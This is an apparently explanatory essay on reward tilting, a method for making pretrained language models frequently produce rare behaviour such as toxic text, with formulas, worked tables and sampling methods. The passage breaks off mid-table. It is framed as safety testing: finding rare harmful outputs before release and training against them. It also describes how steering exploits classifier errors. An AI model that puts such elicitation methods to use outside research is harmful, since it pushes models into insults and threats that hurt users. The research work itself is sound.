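# Reward tilting and rare model behaviour: surfacing what a pretrained model seldom produces, and how the reward model can be exploited

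## Pretrained models, rare outputs and automatic scores

Reward tilting makes a language model often produce text that it would otherwise rarely produce. It is applied here to pretrained models, which have learned to predict text from a large collection of writing but have not yet been trained to be polite or careful. Such a model does write insults and threats, but perhaps only once in a hundred attempts, or once in many thousands. Reward tilting scores each text automatically for the behaviour being studied and multiplies the text's probability by the exponential of its score, so that high-scoring texts become common enough to read, count and train on. The quality of the result is limited by the accuracy of the score, and much of the subject concerns what happens when the score is wrong.

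### A model as a distribution over texts

The base model is the pretrained model before any steering. We treat it as a probability distribution p(x), which assigns each possible text x the probability that the model will produce it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^235 different texts of 50 tokens, so we can't add up the probabilities of all the toxic ones. We can draw samples from the distribution instead, and there are two common ways to do this.

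Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate text one token at a time. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The program draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a finished text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) write this as p(s₁|s₀) × p(s₂|s₀,s₁) × … , where s₀ is the prompt and s₁, s₂ and so on are the tokens. If the first token had probability 0.2 and the second, given the first, had 0.5, the two-token text has probability 0.1. The probability of an existing text is easy to compute, but halfway through a sentence the rest has not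 been generated, so it is hard to tell early whether the finished text will show the behaviour.

Masked diffusion, as described in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024), starts from a text in which every position holds a placeholder called a mask. The network reads the entire text and gives, for each masked position, a probability for every possible token. The sampler fills in some of these positions and runs the network again, repeating until no masks remain. Once filled in, a token stays fixed. In the standard version, according to *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the sampler randomly chooses which positions to fill at each step, regardless of the network's predictions.

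Many different orders of filling in lead to the same text, so its exact probability is hard to compute, and Sahoo and colleagues train their model, MDLM, on a bound on it instead. But at every stage the network produces a provisional version of the complete text, which an ordinary classifier can score. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a steering method built on this property. The paper uses MDLM, a small model with 170 million parameters, and SSD-LM, a 355-million-parameter model that gradually cleans up noisy numerical scores for the words instead of removing masks.

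### Why anyone wants the rare outputs

The base rate of a behaviour is the probability that one ordinary sample from the base model shows it. Singhal and colleagues estimate the base rate of toxic text at 0.3% for MDLM and 1% for SSD-LM. These estimates are imprecise because the test used only 15 prompts with 20 continuations each. The 0.3% is one text out of 300, and even if all 300 were independent draws, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.8%. A base rate also depends on the prompts and on how the behaviour is judged.

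The most obvious reason to look for such outputs is to find them before the public does. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while a deployed model answers billions a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model answering a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, will give one harmful answer a day on average.

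They also put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models many times over. One of these, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took only its most predictable answer. When they drew 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one that an automatic judge marked as harmful. I would not read the 74% too literally, because the judge had 10,000 chances to make a mistake on each request. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. Still, a developer who checks only one answer per request learns little about the rare ones.

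Developers have started to test at a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying about 1.3 million real conversations with a new model in place of the old one. But OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a run of one million.

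Rare outputs can also be used for training. In standard reinforcement learning, the model generates texts, a scorer rates them, and training makes the well-rated ones more likely and the badly rated ones less likely. Zhao and colleagues observe that this directly lowers the probability of a bad text only if the model generates it. As training succeeds, the model generates fewer bad texts, so the direct pressure against them weakens. Some indirect pressure remains, because probabilities sum to one and what the model learns about one text carries over to similar texts. The researchers tested this in a toy setting with outputs of at most two tokens, short enough to compute the total probability of a list of bad words exactly. Standard methods cut that probability quickly and then made little further progress. A method that deliberately sought out bad outputs and trained against them lowered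 it much further, with nearly the same average score. This setting is far from real use, but the mechanism does not depend on the length of the text.

Finally, one may want to know how often the behaviour occurs. The difference between one in ten thousand and one in ten billion matters to a developer deciding whether to release a model, but a small test would probably find no cases at either rate.

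### Why plain sampling fails

The simplest approach is to draw texts from the base model and keep the ones that show the behaviour. With a base rate of 0.3%, a researcher who reads 100 independent samples has a 0.997^100, or about 74%, chance of finding no cases. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the rule that the expected number of cases is the number of samples times the probability, which here gives 0.3.

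| Base rate | Chance that 100 samples contain no case | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one case | Samples for 100 cases on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.3% | 74% | 1,000 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 3 million | 100 million |

When 0.3% of samples are toxic, collecting them by brute force is wasteful but possible. Singhal and colleagues ran MDLM for 1,000 steps per text, so 100 toxic texts would take about 33 million steps, nearly all of them spent on harmless writing. At one in a million, brute force is no longer an option for most people. Estimating the frequency by sampling is also hard, because when the probability is far below one over the number of samples, the observed frequency is almost always zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that a zero cannot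 distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20.

### Scores, and the classifiers that give them

To steer a model towards a behaviour, a program needs a number that measures the behaviour in an output x, called the reward, r(x). The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a high reward normally marks a good output. Here a high reward marks an output that shows the behaviour under study, so a vicious insult gets a high reward if the behaviour is insulting people.

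The reward usually comes from a classifier, a separate network that takes a text and returns the probability P that it is, say, toxic. Researchers then use either the logarithm of that probability, ln P, or its logit, ln(P/(1−P)), which is the logarithm of the odds. When P rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the log-probability rises only from −0.01 to −0.0001, while the logit doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. The log-probability can never exceed zero, but the logit has no upper limit. This difference matters a great deal because the reward is exponentiated.

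The steering classifier, whose score steers the model, is a poor measure of the outcome because steering favours every text it scores highly, including those it gets wrong. Careful experiments therefore also score the finished texts with a held-out classifier, which plays no part in the steering. Singhal and colleagues steered with one public toxicity classifier and checked the results with another, trained on toxicity data in several languages. The two gave different results even on ordinary MDLM samples, generated without steering. The steering classifier labelled 0.3% of them toxic, while the held-out classifier labelled 2.3%. A held-out classifier can also be wrong, and two classifiers trained on similar examples can easily share a mistake.

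### Fluency, variety and distance from the base model

A sampler could also raise the score by producing gibberish containing swear words, or the same insult a thousand times. Three further measures help detect this.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a reference language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so if the reference model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Singhal and colleagues used GPT2-XL, an older autoregressive model, as the reference. Researchers treat low perplexity as a rough sign of fluency. However, a text that keeps repeating one phrase also has very low perplexity, because the next word becomes easy to guess after a few repetitions.

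Distinct n-gram diversity fills that gap. It is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. "The cat and the dog" has five words, four of them different, so its diversity is 80% for single words. Its four word pairs are all different, so its diversity is 100% for pairs. Papers often call the measures for single words, pairs and triples Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3.

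The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The divergence of q from p is the average of ln(q(x)/p(x)) over texts x drawn from q, measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its value depends on which distribution comes first. For example, the divergence of a fair coin from one that lands heads 90% of the time is 0.51 nats, and the divergence of the biased coin from the fair one is 0.37 nats.

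If a sampler q produces only one of the five kinds of toxic text in the distribution p it should imitate, a divergence that averages over q's own samples is barely affected by the four missing kinds. One that averages over samples from p penalises every omission heavily. Zhao and colleagues call the first divergence mode-seeking and the second mass-covering. They train their sampler with the mass-covering one because someone who wants to remove bad outputs needs to find as many kinds of them as possible.

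### Why toxicity, and what the word means here

Much of the experimental work on tilting small language models uses toxic text as its example, mostly for convenience. Free classifiers can score toxicity from the text alone, and small pretrained models produce toxic text rarely enough that finding it is a real challenge. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) asked a small story-writing model to continue "Once upon a time, there was a" and looked for continuations that a public classifier rated as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding them by plain sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws. Small models make such a brute-force check practical, so researchers can compare a more sophisticated sampler's results with the right answer.

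"Toxic" has a fairly specific meaning in this work, taken from the moderation of online comments. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, offers a scoring service called Perspective API. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion, and the service scores insults, profanity, threats and attacks on identity separately. The service closes at the end of December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but many downloadable classifiers were trained on Jigsaw's public datasets. These datasets contain comments from Wikipedia and from Civil Comments, a platform for reader comments. Their labels cover threats, obscenity, insults and identity-based hate, among other things, according to the description of *unbiased toxic roberta*,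 a classifier trained on them.

s-nlp's *Toxicity Classification Model* describes the classifier that Singhal and colleagues used for steering. It reports training on around two million English examples from three Jigsaw datasets, and an AUC of 0.98 and an F1 score of 0.76 on a Jigsaw test set. The AUC means that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 98% of the time. F1 combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic with the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags. If the two shares were equal, each would be 76%, and about a quarter of the flagged comments would be harmless. So the classifier ranks comments very well but is considerably less reliable at labelling them as toxic or harmless.

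People also disagree about what counts as toxic. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people and found that those who had experienced harassment, and members of groups that often face it, were more likely to call a random online comment toxic. A classifier that gives each text a single score applies the same standard for every reader. The classifier was also trained on online arguments, so its scores may not mean the same thing for a story about a quarrel, in which a character says something vile but the narrator does not.

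## What reward tilting does to a distribution

As a formula, reward tilting multiplies p(x) by exp(λ r(x)), where λ, the tilt strength, determines how much the reward counts. The products no longer add up to one, so we divide each of them by their sum, Z. This gives the tilted distribution:

p_λ(x) = p(x) exp(λ r(x)) / Z

The normalising constant Z is the average of exp(λ r(x)) under the base model. At λ = 0, exp(λ r(x)) is 1 for every text, so the tilted distribution is the same as the base model's. As λ grows, probability moves from low-scoring texts to high-scoring ones. Only differences between scores matter, because adding 10 to every score would multiply Z and every product by the same factor, which cancels.

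*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) traces the formula to work in information theory from 1966 and 1975. The term "reward-tilted" is common in current work on generative models, including *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (Shin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), which covers images, proteins and text.

### Why the weight is exponential

Plenty of other multipliers would favour high scores. The exponential is special because it raises the average reward with the least possible change to the base model. To see this, suppose we want the distribution q that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

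J(q) = (average reward under q) − (1/λ) KL(q‖p)

The second term penalizes moving away from the base model, as measured by the KL divergence of q from p. Developers use the same objective to train chat models on human preferences, usually writing β for 1/λ.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof that the tilted distribution is the unique answer. By definition, ln p_λ(x) = ln p(x) + λ r(x) − ln Z. Putting this into the divergence of q from the tilted distribution gives

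KL(q‖p_λ) = KL(q‖p) − λ × (average reward under q) + ln Z

and rearranging gives

J(q) = (1/λ) ln Z − (1/λ) KL(q‖p_λ).

The first term is the same for every q. The second is zero when q is the tilted distribution p_λ and negative otherwise, so only p_λ maximises J.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result with calculus. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one text to another must leave J unchanged, so ln(q(x)/p(x)) must equal λ r(x) plus a constant. The exponential comes from undoing the logarithm.

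### The tilt as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update on evidence. The base model is the prior, meaning what we expect before seeing any evidence. The factor exp(λ r(x)) measures how well each text fits the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior, the updated expectation. If the reward is ln P(a|x), the log-probability that text x shows behaviour a, and λ = 1, the formula becomes Bayes' rule:

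p(x|a) = p(x) P(a|x) / P(a)

Z is then P(a), the overall probability of the behaviour according to the classifier. So tilting by a log-probability at strength 1 is the same as conditioning on the behaviour. A larger λ has the effect of stronger evidence. At λ = 3, for example, the weight is P(a|x)³, the probability that three independent judges would all say yes if each said yes with probability P(a|x).

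On this reading, training with a KL penalty approximates the posterior. Korbak and colleagues argue that it helps to separate choosing the target distribution from sampling from it. Training can go wrong because the target was badly chosen, even if the sampler reproduces it perfectly, or because the sampler misses a good target.

### A yes-or-no score and a 0.3% base rate

Let the reward be 1 for toxic texts and 0 for all others, and the base rate of toxic texts be 0.3%, as in the small MDLM experiment. Each toxic text gets weight e^λ and each other text gets weight 1, so Z = 0.997 + 0.003 e^λ. Half the samples are toxic when the two terms of Z are equal, which requires e^λ = 0.997/0.003 ≈ 332, or λ ≈ 5.81.

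Z is then 1.994. Each toxic text becomes 332/1.994 ≈ 167 times as likely as before, and each harmless text about half as likely. The KL divergence from the base model is the average logarithm of these factors under the new distribution: 0.5 × ln 167 + 0.5 × ln 0.50 ≈ 2.21 nats.

No finite λ makes every sample toxic. As λ grows, the share of harmless texts approaches zero, each toxic text approaches 333 times its original probability, and the KL divergence from the original model approaches ln(1/0.003) ≈ 5.81 nats. The λ needed to make half the samples toxic, ln(0.997/0.003), is also about 5.81, but only because toxic texts are rare. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a study of how training on right-or-wrong rewards changes a model, derives the general formulas behind the other rows below.

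| Share of toxic samples | Tilt strength λ | KL divergence from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3.61 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 5.81 | 2.21 |
| 90% | 8.00 | 4.90 |
| 99% | 10.40 | 5.70 |
| 100% | no finite value | 5.81 |

The same λ produces different rates on different prompts because each prompt has its own normalising constant (Zhao et al., 2024). At λ = 5.81, the model would produce toxic text about 95% of the time on a prompt with a base rate of 5%, but 3% of the time on a prompt with a base rate of 0.01%.

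### Choosing the rate instead of the strength

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, instead start from the share of texts that should have some property, and look for the distribution closest to the base model that has this share. The solution is again unique. When the required share is strictly between 0% and 100%, the solution is a tilt, so choosing the share amounts to choosing λ. When the required share is 100%, the solution is the base model conditioned on the property.

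To find λ, they draw a batch of texts from the base model, weight each by exp(λ r(x)), calculate the weighted share that has the property, and adjust λ until that share is close to the target. In one experiment, they started with a version of GPT-2 that produced biographies of women only 7.4% of the time. They aimed for 50%, which by the formula above requires λ ≈ 2.53 and gives a KL divergence of 0.65 nats from the base model. The model they trained to imitate the tilted distribution reached 36.7%. Part of the gap may come from how they fitted λ, since they stopped once the squared error was below 0.01, which would allow a weighted share as low as 40%. The rest comes from imperfect imitation.

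Many distributions have a 50% rate, so the requirement to stay close to the base model is needed to single out the tilted one. In the toxicity example, a sampler could write harmless text in the usual proportions half of the time and repeat one particular insult the other half. This sampler also reaches 50%, but if that insult made up 1% of the base model's toxic output, the sampler's divergence from the base model would be 4.52 nats, compared with 2.21 for the tilt. The additional 2.30 nats are exactly its divergence from the tilted distribution.

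### Conditioning, thresholds and pure maximisation

With a yes-or-no score, three relatives of the tilt give the same result. We can condition on the behaviour, discard every text below a score of 1, or let λ go to infinity, and each time we are left with the base model's toxic texts in their original proportions. Graded scores separate them. Consider a toy model that can write only four texts, with the classifier's log-probability as the reward:

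| Text | Classifier's P(toxic) | Base model | Conditioning (λ = 1) | Tilt with λ = 10 | Threshold P ≥ 0.9 | Maximisation (λ → ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly remark | 0.001 | 98% | 8% | almost 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sarcastic remark | 0.5 | 1.7% | 70% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Insult | 0.9 | 0.27% | 20% | 77% | 90% | 0 |
| Crude insult | 0.99 | 0.03% | 2% | 22% | 10% | 100% |

Conditioning mostly produces the sarcastic remark, which is far more common than the insults and which the classifier rates as 50% likely to be toxic. Conditioning weights each text by how often a judge would flag it, so it keeps borderline texts as well as clear cases. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, a new judge would call only about 55% of these samples toxic, compared with 1.2% of the base model's.

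A hard threshold excludes borderline texts and ignores all differences above the cut, so the two insults keep their original odds of nine to one. No finite tilt can exclude a text completely. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) proves that some probability always remains below any minimum score. In the table, the friendly remark still has a probability of about 10^-27 at λ = 10. This remaining probability is harmless when the aim is to find toxic text, but it matters more when developers tilt a model away from harm. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) contrasts such tilts with an ideal filter that gives harmful answers a probability of exactly zero.

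Maximising reward alone leaves only the highest-scoring text, or several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues stress that this is a problem even with a perfect reward, since nobody wants a language model that can write only one sentence, however good. Khalifa and colleagues saw this happen when steering GPT-2 towards text that a classifier rated very positive. One of their comparison methods searched for the most probable text under the correct target distribution instead of sampling from that distribution. All 10,000 of its samples were the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism.

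### Why fluency should survive

Divide the tilted probability of one text by that of another, and Z cancels:

p_λ(x) / p_λ(y) = [p(x) / p(y)] × exp(λ (r(x) − r(y)))

If x and y have the same score, the exponential is 1, so tilting leaves their odds unchanged for any λ. If the classifier gives a fluent insult and a garbled one the same score, and the base model is a million times as likely to write the fluent one, the fluent one is still a million times as likely after tilting. The same is true of groups of texts with equal scores. If the score only marks texts as toxic or not toxic, and 5% of the base model's toxic texts are garbled, then 5% of the toxic texts in the tilted distribution are garbled too.

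This is the formal reason to expect tilted samples to be fluent. They should read like the toxic texts the base model writes without tilting, which may be less fluent than its average output. A somewhat higher perplexity after tilting therefore does not prove that anything went wrong.

Some researchers dislike this property. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that if two solutions are equally correct and the base model strongly prefers one, no value of λ will make the other as likely. They change the reward to even out the odds. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, treat the same effect as a failure in image generation. Both groups want a model that finds solutions its base model would rarely produce. But someone who wants to know what the base model itself would write does not want the odds evened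 out.

The formula also means that a text with probability zero stays at zero, because no multiplier can change it. A language model itself rarely assigns exact zeros, because its last step, called the softmax, gives every token a positive probability, and hence every text of finite length. Zeros do appear when the sampling program bans certain tokens or, as it often does, samples only from the most likely ones at each step. Tilting cannot bring back the texts this removes, so a search for rare behaviour should start from the full distribution.

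### The case for trusting tilted samples

We can now state the argument for using tilted samples to study a model.

1. The exact tilt keeps the model's own odds among equally scored texts.
2. The sampler comes close to the exact tilt.
3. The score tracks the behaviour, even where it is highest.

Therefore, the samples are the model's own rare behaviour in fluent form.

Premise 1 is a theorem, while premises 2 and 3 are empirical. Premise 2 is about reaching the target, and premise 3 is about choosing the right one. Korbak and colleagues treat these as separate problems.

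Premise 2 can fail. Khalifa and colleagues also tried ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which would ideally produce an exact tilt. The trained model wrote the sentence about journalism 4,418 times in 10,000 samples. Since the score was yes-or-no, an exact tilt could produce that many copies only if the sentence already made up at least 44% of the base model's very positive texts.

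Wu and colleagues provide larger-scale evidence. They prove that an exact tilt with a right-or-wrong reward never makes a correct answer less likely on any question. They then compared the reasoning model ProRL with the model it was trained from, giving both up to thousands of attempts per question. ProRL solved 36 questions that the original model did not, but failed 163 that the original model solved. Chance cannot explain this imbalance if every question became at least as easy as before, so training did not produce the exact tilt.

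Premise 3 demands more than good average accuracy, because tilting concentrates on the highest-scoring texts, and any mistakes there get the largest multipliers.

### What premise 1 is worth when scores are graded

Premise 1 covers texts with equal scores, but a real classifier hardly ever gives two texts the same score. When the scores differ, tilting multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring text over the other by exp(λ × the difference). GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, a common setting in reinforcement learning that corresponds to λ = 1,000, a difference of 0.1 changes the odds by a factor of about 10^43. At that strength, the pretrained model's original odds hardly matter.

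The tilt strength λ at which garbled text becomes as likely as fluent text depends on the scale of the reward. For example, a classifier might rate a fluent insult 0.99 and a garbled one 0.999, while the base model is 1,000 times as likely to write the fluent one. The two become equally likely when λ times the difference in their rewards equals ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. If the reward is the classifier's log-probability, the difference is only 0.009, so λ must reach about 760. If the reward is the logit, the difference is 2.3, and a λ of about 3 is enough. Both rewards rank all texts in the same order, but the log-probability preserves fluency up to a much larger λ.

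So premise 1 supports the conclusion only if λ times the spread of scores among the texts that show the behaviour is small. If the scores are log-probabilities, texts rated between 0.9 and 1 differ in score by at most 0.105. Tilting then changes their odds relative to each other by at most 11% at λ = 1, and by at most a factor of 2.9 at λ = 10. Changes of this size are tolerable for many purposes. Because the effect of λ depends on the spread of scores, two experiments with the same λ are not comparable unless they use the same kind of score.

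### Behaviour the model could barely produce

A behaviour may be rare because the model seldom starts it, even though the model continues fluently once it has started. It may also be rare because every instance requires a series of nearly impossible token choices. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a behaviour can have positive probability and still be unreachable in practice.

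Suppose a behaviour requires ten tokens in a row, each of which the model gives a probability of one in a million. Its total probability is at most 10^-60, so nobody will ever see it in ordinary use. With a yes-or-no score, the exact tilt can still raise it to 50%, using a λ of 138. Premise 1 holds because all instances keep their relative odds, and premises 2 and 3 could hold as well, but the conclusion would be misleading. The samples would be the model's "own" only in the sense that the softmax never outputs an exact zero, and they would not be fluent as measured by the model's probabilities, because the behaviour has no fluent version for the tilt to preserve.

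Conditioning on a behaviour with a base rate of 0.3% gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the base model is 5.81 nats, or 0.12 nats per token for texts of 50 tokens. On texts sampled from the conditioned distribution, the base model's perplexity is only about 12% higher than the conditioned distribution's own. For the behaviour with a base rate of 10^-60, the KL divergence is 138 nats, and the base model's perplexity is about 16 times as high as the conditioned distribution's.

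Extreme rarity also makes the problem with graded scores worse, because the λ needed for a 50% rate grows with the logarithm of the rarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, a one-in-a-million behaviour needs a λ of about 14. At that λ, a score difference of 0.05 between two toxic texts doubles the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one. At a λ of 138, the same difference multiplies the odds by 1,000. Tilted samples should come with an estimate of the base rate, because they may look equally striking whether the model would write such things once in 300 attempts or never in practice.

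## The cost of sampling a rare behaviour and the methods that lower it

The tilted distribution has a simple formula, but sampling from it directly takes a lot of computation because its normalising constant Z is an average over every possible text. Practical methods therefore draw texts, or pieces of text, from another distribution, called the proposal, and then correct for the difference. These methods differ enormously in how much computation they waste.

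### What brute force costs

Brute-force search, technically called rejection sampling, draws texts from the base model and keeps only those that show the behaviour. If the behaviour's base rate is p, each kept text takes 1/p draws on average, or about 333 when p is 0.3%. The kept texts are exact samples from the base model conditioned on the behaviour.

The method also works with graded scores if we know the highest possible score, r_max. We keep a text x with probability exp(λ(r(x) − r_max)). For the tilt that makes half the samples toxic (a yes-or-no score and λ = 5.81), we keep every toxic text and one in 332 of the others, which takes about 167 draws per kept text. If the score is a log-probability, r_max is zero. Logits have no maximum, so the method works for them only if we cap the score.

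Best-of-n draws n texts and returns the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one of them shows the behaviour is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a base rate of 0.3%, that is 2.4% for n = 8, 9% for n = 32 and about 50% for n = 231. The method is popular because the number of draws is fixed in advance, but it never needs fewer draws per toxic text than rejection sampling. With n = 231, it uses an average of 462 draws for each toxic text it returns, because it discards any extra toxic texts in the same batch.

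### Importance sampling and the KL divergence

Importance sampling keeps all the draws and gives each one a weight. If the proposal is the base model p, the weight is exp(λ r(x)). For any other proposal q, the weight is p(x) exp(λ r(x)) / q(x), which corrects for how often q produces the text. To get approximate samples from the tilted distribution, we resample the draws with probabilities proportional to their weights.

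Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that under fairly general conditions, about exp(KL) draws are necessary and sufficient for importance sampling, where KL is the divergence of the target from the proposal. When the proposal is the base model and the target is the base model conditioned on toxic text, this divergence is 5.81 nats, so importance sampling needs about exp(5.81) ≈ 333 draws, about as many as rejection sampling.

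The rule can underestimate the number of draws needed. For the 50% tilt, the divergence is 2.21 nats, so the rule gives 9 draws, but 97% of batches that size contain no toxic text, and reweighting cannot add any. The theorem assumes that the logarithm of the ratio between target and proposal probabilities stays close to its average on samples from the target. Here the logarithm is 5.12 for the toxic half and −0.69 for the harmless half, so it is never near the average of 2.21.

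Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, give an exact condition for estimates of rare-event probabilities. The number of draws, n, must be much larger than the ratio itself on typical samples from the target. Plain sampling is therefore reliable only when n is far above 1/p. For the 50% tilt, the ratio is 167 on half the target's samples, so we need many times 167 draws. With 1,670 draws, we would expect five toxic texts, and the chance of having none would be below 1%.

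An older approach calculates the cost from the variance of the weights. For the 50% tilt it gives 84, between the other two figures. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that variance is sensitive to rare, very large weights, while the KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which reduces the effect of the large ones. The variance-based figure is never smaller than the KL-based one and can be arbitrarily larger.

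If a tilt moves the model by a fixed amount per token, any method that scores only finished texts needs exponentially more draws as the texts get longer. At 0.1 nats per token, the divergence is 5 nats for a 50-token text, which requires around 150 draws, and 20 nats for a 200-token text, which requires around 500 million.

### Some tilts are hard for every method

Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, show that some rewards, even very simple ones, almost certainly have no efficient sampler. They study diffusion models that produce lists of numbers, and assume perfect access to the pretrained model. An efficient sampler exists if the reward is linear (a weighted sum of the numbers), the square of a weighted sum, or the sum of a few such squares. But if the reward is minus the square of a weighted sum, sampling is intractable in the worst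 case.

The proof reduces a classic puzzle to sampling from a tilted distribution. The puzzle is to decide whether you can put a plus or minus sign in front of each number in a list of whole numbers so that the total is zero. For 3, 5 and 8 you can, since 3 + 5 − 8 = 0, but for long lists of large numbers, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. In the proof, the base model chooses each sign by a coin flip, which is trivial to sample, and the reward is a large negative multiple of the squared total. If any solution exists, the tilted distribution puts more than 99% of its probability on solutions. Anyone who could sample from it quickly, even approximately, could therefore solve the puzzle by checking whether the sampled signs make the total zero.

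The conclusion depends on the standard but unproved assumption that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Moitra and colleagues point out that their hard cases use exponentially large coefficients, and that the theorem does not rule out an efficient algorithm for moderate coefficients.

This result rules out a general guarantee of fast sampling, because the tilted distribution can be infeasible to sample from even when the base model and the reward are both easy to compute. A faster sampler therefore has to exploit something specific about the behaviour, usually that unfinished texts already contain hints of how they will end. I don't think we can conclude much about toxicity in particular from this result, because insults are not hidden like the solution to a number puzzle, and a half-finished insult is often recognisable.

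### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo uses these hints to abandon unpromising texts early. It develops several partial texts in parallel, called particles, and repeats three steps, which *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) calls extend, reweight and resample:

1. **Extend.** Each particle gets another token, drawn from the proposal. The simplest proposal is the base model itself.
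2. **Weight.** Each particle gets a weight that depends on how promising it now looks compared with one step earlier.
3. **Resample.** The program draws a new set of particles from the old one, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights. It copies promising texts, sometimes several times, and drops others. All particles then start again with equal weights.

The weights come from a twist function ψ, which takes an unfinished text and estimates the expected final weight exp(λ r). In the version that Zhao and colleagues use for language models, the weight at step t is

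w_t = [p(s_t | earlier tokens) / q(s_t | earlier tokens)] × [ψ(text after step t) / ψ(text before step t)]

The first factor corrects for the difference between the proposal and the base model, so it equals 1 when they are the same. The second factor is the change in the twist. At the last step, the actual exp(λ r) replaces the twist's estimate.

If we multiply the weights along one text, each intermediate twist value appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they all cancel. This leaves exp(λ r), apart from the proposal correction and a constant. The twist therefore does not change the sampler's target distribution. With enough particles, any positive twist function leads to the tilted distribution, though a bad one may require an impractical number of them. Without resampling, the method is importance sampling.

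Resampling reduces the variety of the texts, because every copied text replaces a different one. Many programs therefore resample only when the weights have become very unequal. They measure this by the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For four texts, it is 4 if the weights are equal and 1 if one text has all the weight.

### The ideal twist function

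Which twist function would be best? We want the particles at every stage to look like the beginnings of texts from the tilted distribution. The probability of a beginning b under the tilted distribution is the sum over all its possible endings e:

p_λ(b) = Σ p(b) p(e | b) exp(λ r(b, e)) / Z

Since p(b) and Z do not depend on the ending, we can take them out of the sum:

p_λ(b) = p(b) × [average of exp(λ r) over the base model's endings for b] / Z

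The factor in brackets is the ideal twist, ψ*(b), which is the expected final weight given the unfinished text b. If the target is the base model conditioned on toxicity, the final weight is 1 for toxic texts and 0 for the rest, so ψ*(b) is the probability that the base model will turn b into a toxic text.

The twist must be built from the average of exp(λ r), which differs from the exponential of the average score. Suppose 1% of a beginning's endings are toxic and score 1, the rest score 0, and λ = 5.81. The average of exp(λ r) is then 4.3, while exp(λ × average score) is 1.06. A beginning with no toxic endings would get 1 on either measure, so a twist built from the average score would hardly distinguish the two beginnings, although the first should get more than four times the weight of the second.

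Nobody can compute ψ* for a real language model, since that would require going through every possible ending. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that researchers either design a twist by hand or train one. For example, when the aim is a particular grammatical construction, a hand-designed twist can reward partial sentences that contain words typical of it.

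### A run with four particles

Suppose we want toxic continuations of "My neighbour", the base rate is 0.3%, and we have a perfect twist function. The base model is the proposal, and the target is the base model conditioned on toxicity. After a few tokens, the four particles might look like this:

| Particle | Text so far | Twist (chance of a toxic ending) | Share of the weight | Expected copies |
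|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | My neighbour waters the garden | 0.1% | 5% | 0.2 |
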